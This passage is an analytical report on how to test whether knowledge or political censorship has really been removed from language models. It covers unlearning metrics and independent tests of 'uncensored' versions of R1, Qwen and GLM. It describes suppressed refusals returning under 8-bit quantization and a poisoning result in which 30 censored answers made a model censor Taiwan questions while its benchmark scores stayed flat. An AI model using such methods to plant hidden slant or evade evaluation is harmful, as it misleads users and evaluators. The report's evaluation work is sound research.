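| Truth Ratio (correct against wrong answers) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the answer) | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| CKA (overall similarity of activations) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

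Truth Ratio was the second-best measure at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones, but its results for unlearned models did not hold after retraining. Stability alone is not enough to recommend a measure either, because CKA barely changed under quantization but was poor at detecting the knowledge.

UDS has weaknesses. Noisy activations would also lower the answer's probability in the original model, so a method like RMU might score well by disturbing the information without removing it. The formula caps the score at 1, which hides any change beyond what retraining produces. All the unlearned models were versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on TOFU. Without a reference, the second stage alone ranks methods in almost the same order as the full score, but it can't show how close any method comes to erasure.

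The ranking of measures also depends on the setting. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures on a 7-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. BLEU, which counts overlapping words much as ROUGE does, ranked best overall. Truth Ratio scored 0.992 for stability under retraining, compared with 0.234 in the other study. The two studies used different models and data, and Lee and colleagues had rewritten the stability formulas to penalize falls as well as rises. A measure that works in one study therefore needs to be tested again before it is used in another.

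Combined scores can mislead even more. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, a model that still had all the unwanted content scored 0.687 for forgetting, and a reference model that had never seen it scored 0.696. A model trained with gradient ascent to unlearn the content scored higher than both, at 0.774. It also scored highest for resistance to recovery, at 0.881 compared with the reference model's 0.776, largely because it could no longer answer much of anything. Its score for general usefulness was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the reference model.

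### What a supportable claim would say

A developer can make a narrow claim that others could check, but can't demonstrate that a belief is gone under every possible test. The developer should state exactly what they tried to remove and report results separately for each kind of item. In one of Lee and colleagues' models, yes-or-no questions had an average depth score of 0.624, while names, book titles and other answers all scored below 0.05. For a belief, the developer should also state whether the tests covered its consequences or only direct statements of it.

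A claim that something is gone should include a list of the tests used and evidence that each one can detect hidden content in some other model. It should include what access the testers had, because someone who can only type questions can do much less than someone with the weights. It should also include the amount and kind of retraining, because the blended trigger returned after one step in the edited network, but the clean network had also learned it by the fifth. Testers should run the same tests on the reference model, preferably on several copies of it, and the claim should include the developer's method for making sure that the reference lacked the content.

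Finally, the claim should name the version of the model. A result at full precision does not cover a 4-bit copy, and a result for one release does not cover a later fine-tuned one. For a set of 500 facts, a supportable claim might read as follows (the figures are made up):

At both 16-bit and 4-bit precision, version 2.1 gives the old answer to 4% of questions about the 500 facts when the questions are worded differently from those we used for unlearning. Three reference models trained without the facts give it to 3–5%. We then trained each model for 200 steps on 400 of the facts and asked about the other 100. Version 2.1 answered 6% correctly and the reference models 4–7%. The same training restored 70% of the answers in a model that we had only taught to refuse. We did not test prompts optimized against version 2.1, longer training, or questions that combine several facts.

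## Have models sold as fully uncensored been fully changed?

No published test shows that any of these models has been fully changed. Several companies have released modified versions of Chinese language models and say they removed the political censorship. Some of these versions hardly ever refuse a question. But when independent researchers tested one of them, Perplexity's R1 1776, a lower-precision copy refused questions again. In a separate comparison, the model's answers were less accurate than the original's. For most of the others, the only figures come from the companies that made them.

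### Refusal, slant and missing knowledge

A model can fail to inform a user about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 in three ways.

| Problem | What the model writes | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology and no answer | Getting the model to use what it has learned |
| Slant | The government's account, stated as fact | Changing which account the model gives |
| Missing knowledge | A vague or invented account | Training on the missing facts |

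A lower refusal rate is weak evidence that the other two problems have been fixed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) scores answers on sensitive Chinese topics from 0 to 100, with 0 for false information, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. On that scale, a model that starts giving false answers instead of refusing gets a lower score.

Slant also takes several forms. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) distinguishes open endorsement of the official position, euphemism and deflection. One of its examples is a refusal that also endorses the official position.

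### How Perplexity retrained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often skips this step on sensitive Chinese topics. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these prompts and refused only 2.7% outright.

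In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further without cutting anything out of the network. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts first identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize these topics in several languages and used it to search its users' prompts. The search produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, and Perplexity also gathered factual answers for the training.

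Perplexity's page for *R1 1776* describes the model as fully "uncensored" and says that it provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models to estimate how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer. The test covers refusal and some kinds of slant, but not accuracy. The page doesn't say whether the test included topics outside the 300 that Perplexity used for training.

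### Two tests that seem to disagree

Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's own service. They looked for stock answers without reasoning, refusals without reasoning, and refusals after reasoning, and found none.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, did find censorship in R1 1776. They used a program that searches for topics a model will not discuss and uses each one it finds to look for more, rather than working from a fixed list of questions. It counts a topic as refused if the model fails to help with at least half of a set of requests about it. R1 1776 refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics at the usual 16-bit precision, but it refused all ten at 8-bit precision.

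When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologized in almost the same words as the original R1. Damage from rounding alone would be unlikely to reproduce that response, so this is good evidence that Perplexity's training suppressed the old behaviour without erasing it.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running the quantized version, though the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

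The fix could explain why the two teams got different results from the same service. Naseh and colleagues don't say when they sent their prompts, but they consulted some of their web sources on 23 April. If they also queried the model after the fix, they were testing the version that did not censor.

The teams may also have tested different models. Rager and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 built on Meta's Llama, while Naseh and colleagues describe a model about ten times as large. Their tests evidently measure different things, because their results also differ for an unmodified model. DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter version of R1 censored only 0.15% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts, but Rager and colleagues found in their search that it refused a wide range of sensitive topics.

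Rager and colleagues suggest that quantization can bring back restrictions that a developer has removed. This is a conjecture, because they compared the two versions' answers and not their weights, and because 8-bit rounding usually cancels far less of a change than 4-bit rounding.

### Did the answers become more accurate?

Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer the censored questions and compared its accuracy with that of R1 1776. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, judged which answer was more factual on 600 prompts. They chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% and 58.2% of cases, respectively. If R1 1776 and the original R1 were equally accurate, chance alone would rarely move either figure more than about four points from 50%.

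In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The original R1 correctly traced his activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s.

Naseh and colleagues suggest that the further training may have harmed R1's accuracy. R1 1776 could have learned to answer in a more critical tone without learning more facts, which would fit the example of Qin. But the judges only chose the better of two answers, so the result doesn't show how often either model was wrong, and style may have influenced their choices. The comparison does show that the original R1 had learned many of the facts it would not state.

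A second comparison is weaker evidence. In 69.8% of cases, GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answer as closer than R1 1776's to the answer from a third model, o3-mini-high. Naseh and colleagues take this to suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased. But an answer can also differ from o3-mini-high's because it is less accurate or has a different emphasis. In addition, o3-mini-high is not entirely neutral. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) found some propaganda in its answers in Simplified Chinese, though in only 2 of 1,200 answers in English.

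Naseh and colleagues prompted R1 1776 only in English. *Analysis of LLM Bias* found that the original R1's slant on a broad range of topics appeared in Chinese and almost never in English, so testing R1 1776 in English could miss a slant that remains in Chinese.

### Multiverse Computing's claim to have removed the weights

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing makes a stronger claim than Perplexity. Its *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) announced R1 Slim, which has 300 billion fewer parameters than R1. The company says it located the weights "storing political topic restrictions" and removed them. It then retrained the model to restore its accuracy, a step it calls healing.

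The announcement names six general benchmarks on which R1 Slim lost little accuracy. For censorship, it gives example answers and states that extensive tests found no remaining effect. It reports no rates from those tests. It also says all the steps "are documented and reproducible for independent review", but it doesn't include the documentation.

Even if R1 Slim no longer censors anything, the restrictions may not have been in the weights the company removed. After deleting nearly half the network, the company trained the rest, and that training alone could have changed the answers, as it did in R1 1776. To separate the effects of deletion and training, the company would have to apply the same compression and retraining to a copy that kept the supposed censorship weights.

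In July 2026 the company released versions of two more Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) says that the company "identified and removed the specific weights responsible". It contrasts this with prompts or a filter "that a user could bypass or that could resurface unpredictably". But changes to weights are not necessarily permanent either, as the 8-bit copy of R1 1776 showed.

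The evidence for these two models comes from an internal benchmark of harmful requests, other sensitive prompts and Chinese political questions. Multiverse Computing says that the models moved towards the response rates of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.1, which it regards as uncensored by default. A response rate counts answers whether or not they are true. The text includes scores for coding and reasoning, such as 79.47 on one coding test for the new Qwen model and 82.01 for the original, but no score for censorship. It also omits how many political questions the benchmark contains, which languages they are in, and who judged the answers.

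No independent team appears to have published a test of any of these models.

### What the company's own research measured

Researchers at Multiverse Computing have published one method in detail, in *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025). It adjusts a model's activations while the model runs and does not remove weights. The researchers tested it on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse. They used another language model to classify the answers, counting state-aligned and evasive ones as refusals too.

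The table shows their results for three Qwen models. The last row gives the company's figures for Quasar 1.1, a later product that uses the same method. Its starting point is the unmodified GLM-5.2.

| Model | Political prompts refused, before | Political prompts refused, after | Harmful requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80B | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 4B | 81.5% | 34.7% | 78% |
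| Qwen3-Next Instruct, 4B | 89.1% | 32.7% | 55% |
| Quasar 1.1 | 71.2% | 41.0% | 93% |

The unmodified Qwen models refused 98% or 99% of the harmful requests. After modification, the largest model kept this protection, but the two small ones lost much of it. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way, so a change aimed at political refusals affects the others too.

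A model with no political censorship left may still refuse some political prompts. The researchers consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40% a reasonable target, because some of the prompts could count as incitement to insurrection. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of a similar, possibly identical, collection of prompts. Refusal rates on such a collection combine political censorship with ordinary safety refusals, so neither 24% nor 41% measures how much censorship is left.

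Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* says that the inherited restrictions "are gone", but also that the new model removes the behaviour "at inference time", meaning while it runs. A change of that kind is designed to suppress the restrictions, which would return if someone ran the model without it.

García-Ferrero and colleagues are more cautious about what their method achieves. They measured refusal and did not check whether the new answers were correct. They also note that the method can bring out only what a model has already learned, so it can't supply facts or viewpoints missing from the training data. But they found that heavily censored Qwen models still had substantial knowledge of the sensitive topics.

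Their analysis also gives some reason to doubt that political refusal is stored in a few removable weights. At the layer where their measure best predicted refusal, the signal was spread over many dimensions, and the ten largest made up only 1.9% of its total size. However, they measured activations rather than weights, and in a different model from those the company says it cut.

### When the refusals stop but the official line remains

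*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compares two models, one of them Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with versions that other people had edited to stop them refusing. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked each version open questions and measured how likely it was to answer "yes" to paired statements, one on each side of a dispute.

| Measure | Original Qwen | Edited Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 27 answers about 1989 | 23 | 0 |
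| Answers with "an inalienable part of China" or a similar phrase, out of 243 | 166 | 115 |
| "Yes" to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", in Simplified Chinese | 100% | 98% |
| The same statement in English | 90% | 80% |

The edit removed every refusal but left much of the slant. The edited model sometimes called the events of 1989 a "political turmoil", the Chinese government's term, without attributing it to the government.

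The original model already contained some of the facts it refused to state. In Traditional Chinese, it was about as likely to accept the statement that the army fired on civilians in 1989 (57%) as its denial (58%). After the edit, it was 63 percentage points more likely to accept the statement than the denial. The edit added no information, so the model must already have learned what happened.

The results on Taiwan are harder to interpret because its status is disputed. The scores measure how close a model is to the position of Taiwan's government, and they depend heavily on wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the edited model's rate of "yes" answers fell from 80% to 9% in English but was still 80% in Simplified Chinese. A company that tested only the second wording in English might conclude that the slant had gone.

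A single yes-or-no question can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if an edit has exposed a hidden belief. In a small pilot, the edited version of the second model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, switched to "yes" when asked whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic of China. The full study found that the edit had made the model more likely to say "yes" to statements on both sides.

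Ko tested only 2-bit copies, and the edits targeted only refusal, so the results don't show how much slant remains in R1 1776, which Perplexity trained on factual answers.

### Newer claims from other companies

Two more companies released modified Qwen models in October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, found no independent replication of either company's results as of 1 November.

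Interpretic AI says that a "targeted weight edit" reduced censored answers to 113 sensitive questions from 98 (86.7%) to 4 (3.5%). The questions come from published academic research, so the test depends less on the company's own choices. But Interpretic asked them only in Chinese, did not say which language model judged the answers, and published no paper or code. It cautions that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

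Hirundo trained a Qwen programming model to drop censorship, bias and propaganda. On the company's own 500-question benchmark, the share of answers with any of these fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. To look for bias outside political questions, Hirundo also asked the original model to write the same web service for different clients. It found that attackers could exploit 70% of the versions written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one.

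After the training, this gap and two others were no longer statistically significant. But in another comparison, the modified model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo tested one model on one task and cannot tell whether anyone introduced the original gaps deliberately. Even so, a benchmark of political questions would not have detected any of these gaps.

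### Training a new model on a censored one's answers

Companies can also use a Chinese model's answers to train a different model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and found that the censorship had not carried over.

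This may depend on what the training answers contain. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the answers may have included little political material. But a small number of censored answers can be enough to make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and the resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not have noticed the censorship.
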